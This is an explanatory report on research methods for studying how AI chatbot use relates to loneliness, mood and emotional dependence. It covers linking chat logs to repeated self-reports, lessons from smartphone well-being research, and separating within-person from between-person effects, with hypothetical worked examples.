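# Using chat logs and repeated momentary self-reports to study how AI chatbots affect loneliness, mood and dependence

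## What the method is and the problem it is meant to solve

People who use AI chatbots heavily tend to report more loneliness than people who use them lightly, but we can't tell from this alone whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. One proposed way to find out is to combine two records from the same person. The first is the chat log, a time-stamped record of the person's messages and the chatbot's replies. The second comes from experience sampling, which clinical researchers call ecological momentary assessment (EMA), where people repeatedly answer a few short questions about how they feel during their ordinary days. Researchers can then match the two records by time and compare how someone felt before and after using the chatbot.

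Estimates of how many people this concerns depend a good deal on how pollsters ask. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Ten percent use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

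*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is about 5% of internet users and close to Pew's 4%. Among people in Britain who use chatbots at least weekly, 31% do so for personal and emotional support, according to *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026).

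If heavy use makes people lonelier, users have a reason to cut down, companies have a reason to redesign products that encourage long sessions, and regulators have grounds to require such changes. But the same limits might take away something that helps if the link exists because lonely people turn to chatbots. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help.

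### Four explanations for one correlation

Several studies have found an association between heavier AI use and loneliness or depression. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent longer with it each day were lonelier. In a survey of over 20,000 US adults led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis, people who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of moderate depression, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary.

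The pattern is not uniform, though. An unrelated 2025 paper, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, studied users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly when it was intense. Hours of use alone are therefore probably the wrong measure, which is one reason to study the text of the conversations.

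The most mundane explanation is that people already differed long before they had a chatbot. Someone who is shy, or ill, or works nights may be lonely for years and also have many empty evenings. One respondent to the Elon survey wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and added that AI met their social needs. Similarly, the Character.AI study found that people with smaller offline social networks more often named companionship as their main use.

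Loneliness may also affect use from one day to the next, as when a person opens the chatbot only on evenings when they feel alone. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect (loneliness) is really the cause. In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Reverse causation and long-standing differences between people both produce a selection effect, in which people who already differ, or who already feel worse, use chatbots more.

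Another explanation, and the one that worries people, is that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The usually proposed mechanism is displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This fits displacement, but chatbot engagement and time with people were measured in the same follow-up survey. The pattern could also arise if people turned to chatbots after losing company, for example because their friends had moved away during the year.

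Chatbot use could reduce loneliness or increase it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes how each could happen. Reassurance and conversation from a chatbot might make up for missing company, or steady, undemanding support might make real people feel harder to deal with. Most users in the Elon survey reported effects closer to the first, with 77% saying they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI and only 7% saying their bot at times makes them feel lonely. But users may be poor judges of the slower effect, because someone can feel better after every conversation while gradually seeing fewer friends.

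Finally, a third factor may affect both loneliness and chatbot use. A break-up or a week of flu can make a person lonelier and also lead them to use the chatbot more, even if neither change affects the other. A factor like this that varies from day to day is called a time-varying confounder, and it causes more trouble for the method than anything else discussed here.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an account of the Character.AI study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, raises the possibility of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to companions and then see even less of other people. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which explanations apply. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* is typical. It used three questions on loneliness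 and one on how often the respondent uses chatbots, answered on a scale from "never" to "very often". Each person has one loneliness score and one usage score, and all four explanations predict that the two will rise together.

### What each record lacks

For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates exported their full account histories and chose to share them, a procedure known as data donation. Each row of these chat logs held a user identifier, a conversation title and identifier, a creation time, the student's text and the model's reply. Researchers can use these logs to work out when a person used the chatbot, roughly for how long, and what for.

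Chat logs don't reliably show how a person felt. Someone can ask for help with a spreadsheet while miserable, or type "I'm so lonely" as a line in a role-play. Logs also contain nothing from the hours when the person wasn't using the chatbot, which make up most of the day and include all the hours a researcher needs for comparison.

Experience sampling collects data during those hours. Several times a day, a person's phone shows a prompt (a request to answer a short questionnaire), and they report how they feel at that moment instead of recalling the past week. People's reports of their own chatbot use are less trustworthy. In the Character.AI study, just under 12% of 1,131 users gave companionship as their main motive, yet slightly over half described their chatbots in words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions were mainly about emotional and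 social support. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a main motive is narrower than a topic of conversation and only 244 people donated transcripts, but the gap is still very large.

The study closest so far to the full method provides a second example. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and combined daily questionnaires with account data. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported spending clearly less time on AI than the one-day group (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). Anyone with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the habit had changed, but the account data showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or minutes. Only 326 people shared account data, while 442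 answered the survey, so the two results might disagree partly because they describe different people.

Researchers therefore want to link chat logs to self-reports. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that wants companies to open their data to outside study, lists a way to relate transcripts to measures such as loneliness among the things researchers need. Linking the records is hard. *Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device to Identify Loneliness Among Older Adults* describes a similar plan without chatbots. A device would detect how much participants talked, and participants would rate their loneliness for every six-hour interval over two weeks. The two sets of data overlapped so little that the researchers had to abandon the planned analysis.

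### One participant, one day

A hypothetical participant, Ruth, has donated her chat log and answers three prompts a day by rating how lonely she feels at that moment, from 0 to 100.

| Time | What happens | Chat log | Ruth's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First prompt | Empty | Loneliness 20 |
| 12:40–12:55 | The chatbot rewrites a work email for her | Times and full text | Nothing |
| 15:00 | Second prompt | Empty | Loneliness 25 |
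| 17:45 | She quarrels with her sister on the phone | Empty | Nothing, unless a later prompt asks |
| 18:30–19:20 | She tells the chatbot about the quarrel | Times and full text | Nothing |
| 21:00 | Third prompt | Empty | Loneliness 60 |

The midday session falls between two ratings, so the email did not cause Ruth's morning rating of 20. A researcher can't conclude anything from a five-point rise on one Tuesday, but over two months could compare her afternoon ratings on days with and without a midday session.

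Researchers can use the 15:00 rating to test the other direction, whether loneliness leads to use, because it comes before the evening session. If Ruth's evening sessions are longer on days when her afternoon rating is higher than usual for her, that is evidence that loneliness leads to use. A single survey could not provide this evidence.

The evening is much harder to interpret. Ruth's loneliness rose from 25 to 60, with a fifty-minute chatbot session in between. That 35-point rise shouldn't simply be attributed to the chatbot, because the quarrel came before the session and probably explains both the session and the loneliness. Her loneliness may even have been at 80 when she opened the chatbot, and talking may have brought it down to 60. No prompt arrived between the quarrel and the session, so we can't tell from the record whether the chatbot helped her, hurt her or made no difference.

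Searching the chat log for quarrels and adjusting for them would not work, because the log contains only the quarrels Ruth told the chatbot about. It is blank for the evenings when she quarrelled and rang a friend instead, and the comparison needs those evenings. The self-report prompts therefore have to include a question about whether she has argued with anyone since the last prompt.

With that question added and enough days of data, a researcher can compare quarrel evenings when Ruth used the chatbot with quarrel evenings when she did not. This is a real improvement, but the comparison could still mislead, because Ruth may go to the chatbot only after the worst quarrels, or only when the friend does not pick up.

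Zhao and colleagues write that observational studies cannot separate the effects of AI from differences that existed beforehand. This is true of one-off surveys. Repeated records do better because they compare Ruth with herself. Her shyness and her job are the same on Tuesday as on Wednesday, so they cannot explain why the two days differ. Researchers call a departure from a person's own usual level a within-person change, and the gap between one person's usual level and another's a between-person difference. Something that happens on only one of the days, such as a quarrel, could still explain a within-person change.

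The log also covers only one account with one company, so it misses conversations held elsewhere. In the Elon survey, 47% of companion users regularly used two or more chatbots. If Ruth had talked about her quarrel on a different service, the analysis would have counted Tuesday evening as an evening without a chatbot.

### Four outcomes and their speeds

Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated. People can feel lonely in company or content alone, so Fang and colleagues measure loneliness separately from socialising. Mood is how good or bad, tense or calm, someone feels at the moment. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life, such as sleep or work. Dependence and problematic use can occur separately, though they are often grouped together. One person might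 depend heavily on ten minutes of conversation each night, while another might lose whole afternoons to a chatbot they feel nothing for.

Mood can change within minutes, as Ruth's presumably did at 17:45. Loneliness changes both quickly and slowly. Her rating at 21:00 reflects the evening she has just had, but her usual level depends on whom she can call, which changes over months. Dependence and problematic use are by definition patterns, and they don't develop within a few hours, so asking about them three times a day would mostly annoy people. It makes more sense to ask about mood and momentary loneliness in every prompt, and about dependence and problematic use in a longer questionnaire every week or month.

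An outcome that changes quickly can still be hard to influence. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, but did not significantly change emotional state. One likely reason is that many things affect mood during a day, which makes a small lasting effect hard to detect. Differences in how competent and autonomous people felt appeared only at the follow-up, two weeks after the experiment ended.

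The choice of outcome measure can determine whether a study finds evidence that chatbots make people lonelier or that lonely people seek out chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

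## What research on smartphones and well-being teaches

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether smartphones and social media make people unhappy, and much of the argument has been about their own methods. For instance, they relied on people's memory of their screen time and chose among thousands of possible analyses after seeing the data. New chatbot studies can avoid at least some of these problems.

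### Asking people how much they use their phones

Most early studies asked people to estimate how long they spent on their phones or on social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) collected research that had both asked people about their use and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, with a combined sample of 52,007, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two measures therefore shared only about 14% of their variation (the square of 0.38).

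The average estimate came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so a simple correction, such as subtracting a fifth, wouldn't work. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use (0.25). Problematic use is about compulsion and harm rather than hours, so this may not be a fault in the questionnaires, but their scores can't be used as a measure of time spent.

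The effect of errors in self-reported phone use depends on whether they are random. Random errors mostly make a real association look weaker than it is, while systematic errors can create an association where none exists. Suppose lonely and contented people both use their phones for three hours a day, but the lonely ones remember it as four. A survey would then wrongly show that lonely people use their phones more.

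Parry and colleagues think the errors in self-reported use are probably systematic. Several of the studies they reviewed found that accuracy depends on how much a person uses the device, and one found that it depends on well-being. According to *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*, people who are more depressed or lonely misjudge their use by more. The error also differed by sex in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, where 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day but logged 102. Women reported 59 more minutes a day than men, but logged only 23 more.

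Using logs instead of self-reports can change a study's conclusion. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the two measures in 495 adolescents. Their estimates of use over the past year correlated with internalizing symptoms (such as anxiety and low mood), but their logged use did not. Both measures correlated with externalizing symptoms (such as aggression), and all of these associations were very small. When asked just after the tracking period, the adolescents estimated their use during it quite accurately on average (1.63 hours against 1.64 logged), so having to recall a long period may account for much of the error in past-year estimates.

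Bad measurement probably doesn't explain all the conflicting results, though. Schweizer (2026), in *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, cites a meta-analysis in which the link between social media and mental health was the same whether researchers logged use or asked about it. Logs have errors too, because some trackers count an app running in the background as an app in use.

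Even so, a chatbot study should measure the amount of use from the chat log. Researchers may also want to ask participants how much they think they use the chatbot, since feeling that they use it too much could matter in its own right. They should analyse the answer as a perception, not as a number of minutes.

### Choosing among 600 million analyses

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of three large US and UK surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions from some of the same data. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, and attributes much of the conflict to the many ways of analysing such surveys.

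In the British survey, adolescents answered 24 questions about their well-being and their caregivers answered 25. A researcher could average any subset of either list, which gives 2²⁴ − 1 options for the first and 2²⁵ − 1 for the second. There are also six ways to measure technology use, and a choice of whether to include control variables, meaning other factors such as family income that the analysis holds constant. The total is

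(2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752 analyses.

A researcher who tries a few dozen of these analyses and publishes the most striking one may not realise they have selected it. Orben's remedy is a specification curve, in which the researcher runs all the defensible analyses, orders the results by size and reports the whole range. For the British survey, she ran 20,004 of the 604 million defensible analyses.

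The median result was a standardised coefficient of −0.032. In other words, adolescents who used technology more by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people are spread) had well-being lower by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. The medians for the two American surveys were −0.035 and −0.005. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben considers probably too little to justify a change in policy. But the medians for parts of the British data show how much the choices matter:

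| Analyses included | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Well-being reported by the adolescent | −0.046 |
| Well-being reported by the caregiver | Close to 0 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
| Hours of social media only | −0.056 |
| Electronic games on weekdays only | 0.013 |

Critics replied that the median was small because Orben and Przybylski had averaged over activities and groups that should be analyzed separately. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) criticized a companion paper by the same pair, which used time diaries, but several of their objections also apply to the specification curve. They objected to combining social media with television, and girls with boys, and to relying on a linear correlation, which can be tiny even when the heaviest users do much worse. In an Irish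 survey, 12.0% of heavy screen users were classified as having adjustment problems, against 6.4% of light users.

Their objection to the control variables is the hardest to settle. Orben and Przybylski controlled for factors such as the parents' distress and how close the child was to them. If heavy screen use upsets parents, and upset parents make children unhappy, then controlling for the parents' distress removes part of the effect being measured. But if distressed parents leave their children in front of screens, the effect of the distress will be mistaken for an effect of screens unless the analysis controls for it.

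In 2022 critics reran the specification curve on the same three surveys. They reproduced the original results, then separated the kinds of media and the sexes and dropped controls that might be part of how screens affect well-being. For girls' social media use, the median associations were between −0.11 and −0.24. These were much stronger than the original results, and stronger than the associations between mental health and binge drinking or hard drugs in the same data. Both sides' numbers seem to be right, but they measure different things. An average that includes boys watching television is of little use to a parent worried about a daughter's Instagram use. The stronger associations aren't any better evidence of causation, however, since unhappy girls may simply spend more time on social media.

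Chatbot researchers will face the same choices with even more variables, because they can classify every conversation. They should decide which kinds of use to separate before they look at the outcomes. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and telling it about a divorce probably shouldn't be counted together, as the Character.AI results already suggest. Researchers should also avoid controlling for anything that chatbot use might change. For example, an analysis meant to detect whether chatbots displace friends would remove that effect if it controlled for time with friends. Researchers can also run a specification curve on chatbot data if they list the defensible analyses beforehand.

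### An average effect of zero

Analyzing girls and boys separately still groups together people who may respond differently to social media. If it improves mood in half of a group and worsens it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that social media affects no one.

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences with experience sampling in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They asked 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15, six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and how long they had spent on social media in the past hour. The adolescents answered 83% of the prompts on average, giving 2,155 responses. On average, they felt neither better nor worse at moments when they had been looking at social media without posting or messaging. But when the researchers estimated the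 association for each adolescent, they reported that 46% felt better at those moments, 10% worse and 44% about the same.

Those figures became the best-known evidence for what media researchers call person-specific effects, but they are less reliable than they look. The percentages fit a group of 61, so the 10% who felt worse were six adolescents. The cut-off between "the same" and "better" was a correlation of 0.10, and each adolescent gave only about 34 answers. A correlation from 34 answers has a standard error of about 0.17, so an adolescent could easily be misclassified. As a rough check, suppose the true correlation was 0.08 for all of them. Chance alone would then put about 45% above 0.10 and 15% below −0.10, which is not far from what Beyens and colleagues reported.

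Beyens and colleagues tested whether the adolescents differed by more than chance in how they responded to social media. They found that the adolescents did differ in their responses to looking at social media in general, but found no evidence of this for actively posting and messaging. The results therefore support the claim that adolescents respond differently to some kinds of use, but don't reliably show which six were worse off.

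Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, object to the approach more generally. People vary in nearly everything psychologists measure, so they consider it nearly circular to report that people vary in this relation too. They want researchers to say in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter, and then estimate what share of the population has a larger one. They say researchers interested in particular people should study each person intensively instead of inferring individual effects from a group model.

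It is also unclear whether a person's response to social media is a stable trait. *Changing or stable?* estimated the effect for each adolescent in two separate experience-sampling studies. The two estimates correlated at only 0.11, so the first study's results were almost no help in predicting who would seem worst affected in the second. Adolescents' responses may have changed, but noise in the individual estimates could also explain the low correlation.

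Differences between people matter for chatbots because the public worry is largely about a vulnerable minority. A study should estimate how much people differ as well as the average, and it will need far more than 34 answers per person to do this well. Repeating the experience sampling with the same people some months later would also help. No one should tell a participant after a single week of sampling that chatbots are bad for them.

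### Pairing logs with daily ratings

In Beyens and colleagues' study, the adolescents reported their own use and their happiness in the same questionnaire. According to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, the great majority of experience-sampling studies on the subject have also compared use and mood at the same moment, usually finding no association. Even a clear association would not show whether the mood or the scrolling came first.

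Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, used a design much closer to the one this report describes. With researchers at Google, they logged the phones of 10,099 American adults for up to four weeks, about a quarter of a million days of data. At eight each morning, participants rated how they had felt over the last day on a five-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". The team averaged phone use and mood by week and tested whether one week's phone use predicted the next week's mood, and the reverse. They separated differences between people from changes within a person.

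Time on social apps did not predict mood, whether people were compared with each other or with their own usual use. Time on other apps did. People who used these apps more than other people tended to have worse moods the following week (a standardised coefficient of 0.051), but when someone used them more than usual, their mood the following week was slightly better (0.025). These two results are compatible. Winbush and colleagues compare them to exercise, where people who exercise more have fewer cardiac arrests even though an individual is more likely to have one while exercising. Heavy phone users may have had worse moods for reasons unrelated to their phones, while a week with more free time might bring both more phone use and a better mood.

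In the other direction, people who had a better week than usual tended to use non-social apps slightly more the week after (0.012). All of these effects are tiny. For one participant who used non-social apps for 19 minutes in an average hour, the researchers calculated that a one-point drop in mood would go with an extra 70 minutes of use in every hour. Chatbot researchers would do well to report effects this way, because a coefficient of 0.05 means little to most readers, but anyone can see that 70 extra minutes in an hour is impossible.

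A null result from a study this large is hard to dismiss, but the design was poor at detecting some of the effects people worry about. The researchers rounded each person's weekly mood to a whole point, so smaller shifts often disappeared. A bad hour after an argument online would also barely change a weekly average, although day-to-day analyses gave mostly similar results. Four weeks is too short to detect slow changes. No participants were under 18, and none rated their loneliness.

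The logs also lacked detail because, to protect privacy, the researchers recorded only the category of app and the hour of use. They took the categories from Google's app store, which lists Snapchat as a communication app, so they counted all time on Snapchat as non-social. The logs didn't show what people saw, so reading abuse produced the same record as spending equally long on a friend's wedding photographs.

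Schweizer's study shows why the times in a log matter. She collected screenshots of phone use from 190 people aged 18 to 24 and sent them three prompts a day for a week. People who spent more time on social media and messaging apps reported more anxiety, but total phone time was not associated with anxiety. This seems at odds with Winbush and colleagues' result for social apps, but Schweizer measured anxiety rather than mood, studied younger people, and counted messaging as social. Because the screenshots gave only totals, she had one figure for each person's use and could not tell what anyone had been doing on their phone before a particular prompt.

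Video games are closer to chatbots in one respect, since a single company holds a detailed record of what each customer does. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) persuaded seven game publishers to share telemetry, the automatic record of when people play. They linked six weeks of it to three rounds of questionnaires from 38,935 players. They found little or no evidence that time spent playing affected well-being, though players' motives for playing seemed to matter. Because the questionnaires were two weeks apart, the study could not have detected a mood that lasted an evening. Each publisher's record also missed whatever people played elsewhere, just as one company's chat logs miss conversations with other companies' chatbots.

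Based on these studies, chatbot researchers should log the exact times of use, collect ratings within hours of use, and keep some record of what people did with the chatbot.

### Asking people to stop

All the associations described so far could arise from something else that changes in people's lives. Researchers have therefore run abstention trials, in which they randomly choose who gives up social media for a while, so the two groups should not differ systematically at the start.

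*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the largest deactivation experiments. The researchers paid people to deactivate one of the two services for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with people who deactivated it for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, much like the one Zhao and colleagues found for giving up AI assistants.

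Smaller trials have produced conflicting results, and researchers disagree about how to combine them. Ferguson (2024), in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who thinks social media has harmed a generation of teenagers, and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed trials lasting a day with trials lasting weeks. People who give up a habit may feel worse for the first few days because they miss it. If so, the short trials would offset benefits from the long ones in the pooled average.

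Later work has not clearly supported this reasonable objection. In 2025 Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials of complete abstinence from social media, with 4,674 participants. They found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer abstinence worked better. Also in 2025, Burnell and colleagues pooled trials of any restriction on social media, including trials that only reduced people's time on it, and found a small average improvement. The result depends partly on which trials and outcomes researchers pool. All the averages are small, so the dispute is between a small benefit and none.

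Haidt has another objection, which would apply even to a perfect trial. In his newsletter, After Babel, he argues that social media changes life for a whole group of young people, including those who stay off it. A girl who quits Instagram while all her friends remain may be worse off, even if they would all be better off quitting together. A trial in which scattered individuals abstain can't test for these group effects.

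Trials also need to check whether people actually stop. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, research assistants helped participants take screenshots of their phones' own usage records before and after the trial, which is a much better check than asking them. But participants still know which group they are in, so someone who has heard that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

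An abstention trial with chatbots should therefore last long enough for any discomfort at stopping to pass, with frequent self-reports from the first day so that researchers can measure that discomfort separately. Researchers should also check the chat log for lapses and ask participants what they did with the time, including whether they moved to a different chatbot. Anyone pooling such trials should first decide which trial lengths and outcomes are similar enough to combine.

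### A chatbot answers back

The small effects found for phones are not good evidence that chatbots have small effects too. Phone time mixes maps, films, work and messages, so its average effect could well be near zero. Some people use a chatbot much more narrowly, to talk about themselves every night with something that always replies and seldom sounds impatient. Nothing in Winbush and colleagues' logs corresponds to this kind of use.

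Haidt's argument about groups also applies differently to chatbots. Leaving Instagram can cut a teenager off from her friends, but most conversations with a chatbot are private, and nobody else notices when they end. Having one person give up a chatbot is therefore a fairer test of its effect on that person. The test would still miss any effect of friends being less available because they are talking to chatbots.

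The most useful difference between chat logs and phone logs is that chat logs contain the conversation. A phone log can show that someone spent forty minutes on Instagram, but not what they saw. With chat logs, researchers can separate conversations about homework from those about heartbreak, and look at whether the chatbot encouraged someone to call a friend or to keep talking to it.

But the chatbot's replies depend on how the user already feels. It gives sympathy to someone who writes that they are miserable and a timetable to someone who asks about a train. If researchers compare how people feel after sympathetic and factual replies, the sympathetic ones will look harmful even if they help, because miserable people received them. To account for the same selection effect within a single conversation, researchers need a rating of how the person felt before they started typing.

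## Separating differences between people from changes within a person

Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than light users even if each heavy user feels less lonely on the days they use the chatbot most. Winbush and colleagues similarly found opposite results for phone use and mood when they compared different people and when they compared the same person at different times. Researchers therefore have to keep the two comparisons separate and decide beforehand which, if either, answers their question.

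### Stating the question before collecting data

The question "Do chatbots make people lonelier?" is too vague to answer. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, argue that researchers should first choose a specific causal effect, then pick the design and statistics to suit it. Researchers studying chatbots therefore need to specify which use they are interested in, what they are comparing it with, which outcome they are measuring, and after how long.

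Ruth, the hypothetical participant who quarrelled with her sister, might spend at least 20 minutes talking to the chatbot about personal matters between 18:00 and 20:00, or she might not open it during that time. One well-defined question is whether which of these she does changes how lonely she feels at 21:00. Y(1) is her 21:00 rating if she has the session, and Y(0) is her rating if she doesn't open the chatbot. The effect of the session on that evening is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these ratings, so they have to estimate the missing one from other evenings or other people, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well those evenings or people represent Ruth on that evening.

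A comparison is the easiest part of a study to leave out. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a companion chatbot and had 102 people talk to it for a week. Three times a day, a mood question appeared in the chat after five minutes of conversation. They report that vulnerable users felt short-term relief while using the chatbot. But all 2,142 mood ratings came from people who were already chatting. There were no ratings from before a session or from evenings when people didn't chat, so we can't tell whether watching television would have helped them just as much.

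*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared chatbot conversations with journaling. Participants who discussed a series of topics with a chatbot reported being happier afterwards than those who wrote journal entries on the same topics, especially when the topics were negative. This comparison doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than calling a friend, which may be what a worried parent wants to know.

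Even "not using the chatbot" can mean several things. Ruth might stay off it because a friend has come round or because the service is down, and those evenings would probably feel quite different. Rohrer and Murayama make the same point about obesity, where losing weight by dieting may affect lifespan differently from losing it by exercise.

Researchers also need to define the outcome carefully. *Characterizing the Dynamics of Loneliness, Depression, and the Role of Social Interactions* (Kuczynski, 2023) distinguishes passing loneliness from chronic loneliness. It notes that one person may report being "often" lonely because of a brief spell every day, and another because of a few terrible days. The 12-month study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reached different conclusions with two different measures, so researchers should specify their outcome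 measure in advance.

Researchers should also specify the time lag they want to study. Among the 102 depressed adults in Kuczynski's study, feeling lonely was associated with depressed mood at that moment and three and six hours later. Measuring the immediate effect of a chatbot session requires a prompt soon after it, but a single rating each evening could be enough to study how a whole day's use affects the next day.

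### Drawing the causes

With the question fixed, researchers can draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. A diagram of Ruth's evening might have these arrows:

- Chatbot session → loneliness at 21:00 (the effect in question)
- Shyness → chatbot session, and shyness → loneliness at 21:00
- Quarrel at 17:45 → chatbot session, and quarrel → loneliness at 21:00
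- Loneliness at 15:00 → chatbot session, and loneliness at 15:00 → loneliness at 21:00
- Chatbot session → no call to a friend → loneliness at 21:00

The quarrel connects the session to her later loneliness by a route separate from the chatbot's effect. Statisticians call this a backdoor path because it has an arrow pointing into the session. Shyness and the afternoon's loneliness create two more. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the usual rule, which is to adjust for a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and includes no consequence of the treatment, here the session. To adjust for quarrels, for instance, researchers would compare quarrel evenings only with other quarrel evenings.

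The missing arrows are assumptions too, and often stronger ones. Leaving out an arrow from work stress to the session assumes that work stress never leads Ruth to use the chatbot. The data can seldom confirm this, but the times in a chat log rule out some arrows, since a rating at 21:00 can't have caused a session at 18:30. A study that has only the day's total minutes and one rating can't rule out arrows this way.

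### Two slopes and a blend of both

Shyness is the easiest of these causes to deal with, because it hardly changes from one day to the next. Let xᵢₜ be the minutes that person i spends with the chatbot on day t, and let x̄ᵢ be that person's average over the study. Then

xᵢₜ = x̄ᵢ + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ).

The first part is the person's usual use, which differs between people. The second is the day's departure from it, which varies within a person. Subtracting the average in this way is called person-mean centring. *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* sets out the basic multilevel regression, so called because it treats days as grouped within people, with a separate slope for each part:

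yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁x̄ᵢ + β₂(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is loneliness and β₀ is a constant. The between-person slope β₁ is the difference in average loneliness between people whose usual use differs by a minute. The within-person slope β₂ is the difference in one person's loneliness between days when their use differs by a minute. The term uᵢ is how much more or less lonely a person is than their usual use predicts, and εᵢₜ is the remainder on that day. The equation treats every step on the loneliness scale as equal, which is reasonable for a 0–100 slider but less so for a choice between "not at all", "a little" and "very". There are ordinal versions of the equation for such choices.

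Suppose three people each rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 on a day when they use a chatbot as much as usual, a day when they use it less and a day when they use it more.

| Person | Less use | Ordinary day | More use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 min, loneliness 2.5 | 10 min, loneliness 2 | 20 min, loneliness 1.5 |
| Ben | 20 min, loneliness 4.5 | 30 min, loneliness 4 | 40 min, loneliness 3.5 |
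| Chloe | 40 min, loneliness 6.5 | 50 min, loneliness 6 | 60 min, loneliness 5.5 |

Chloe averages 40 more minutes of chatbot use a day than Ana and is 4 points lonelier, so the between-person slope is 4 ÷ 40 = +0.10 points per minute. But on a day when either of them uses the chatbot for 10 minutes more than her own average, she is half a point less lonely than usual, so the within-person slope is −0.5 ÷ 10 = −0.05 points per minute.

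A researcher who ignored the names and fitted one line through all nine days would get a slope of +0.07. This pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two. Measured in squared distances from the overall mean of 30 minutes, differences between people make up 2,400 of the 3,000 units of variation in use, or 80%, and changes within people make up the other 20%:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.07

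The pooled slope describes neither the people nor their days, and it would change if the study recruited people with more similar habits.

The within-person slope is consistent with chatbots helping lonely people, but it doesn't prove that they do. The between-person slope could come from lonely people choosing chatbots, from slow harm that years of heavy use did to Chloe, or from both.

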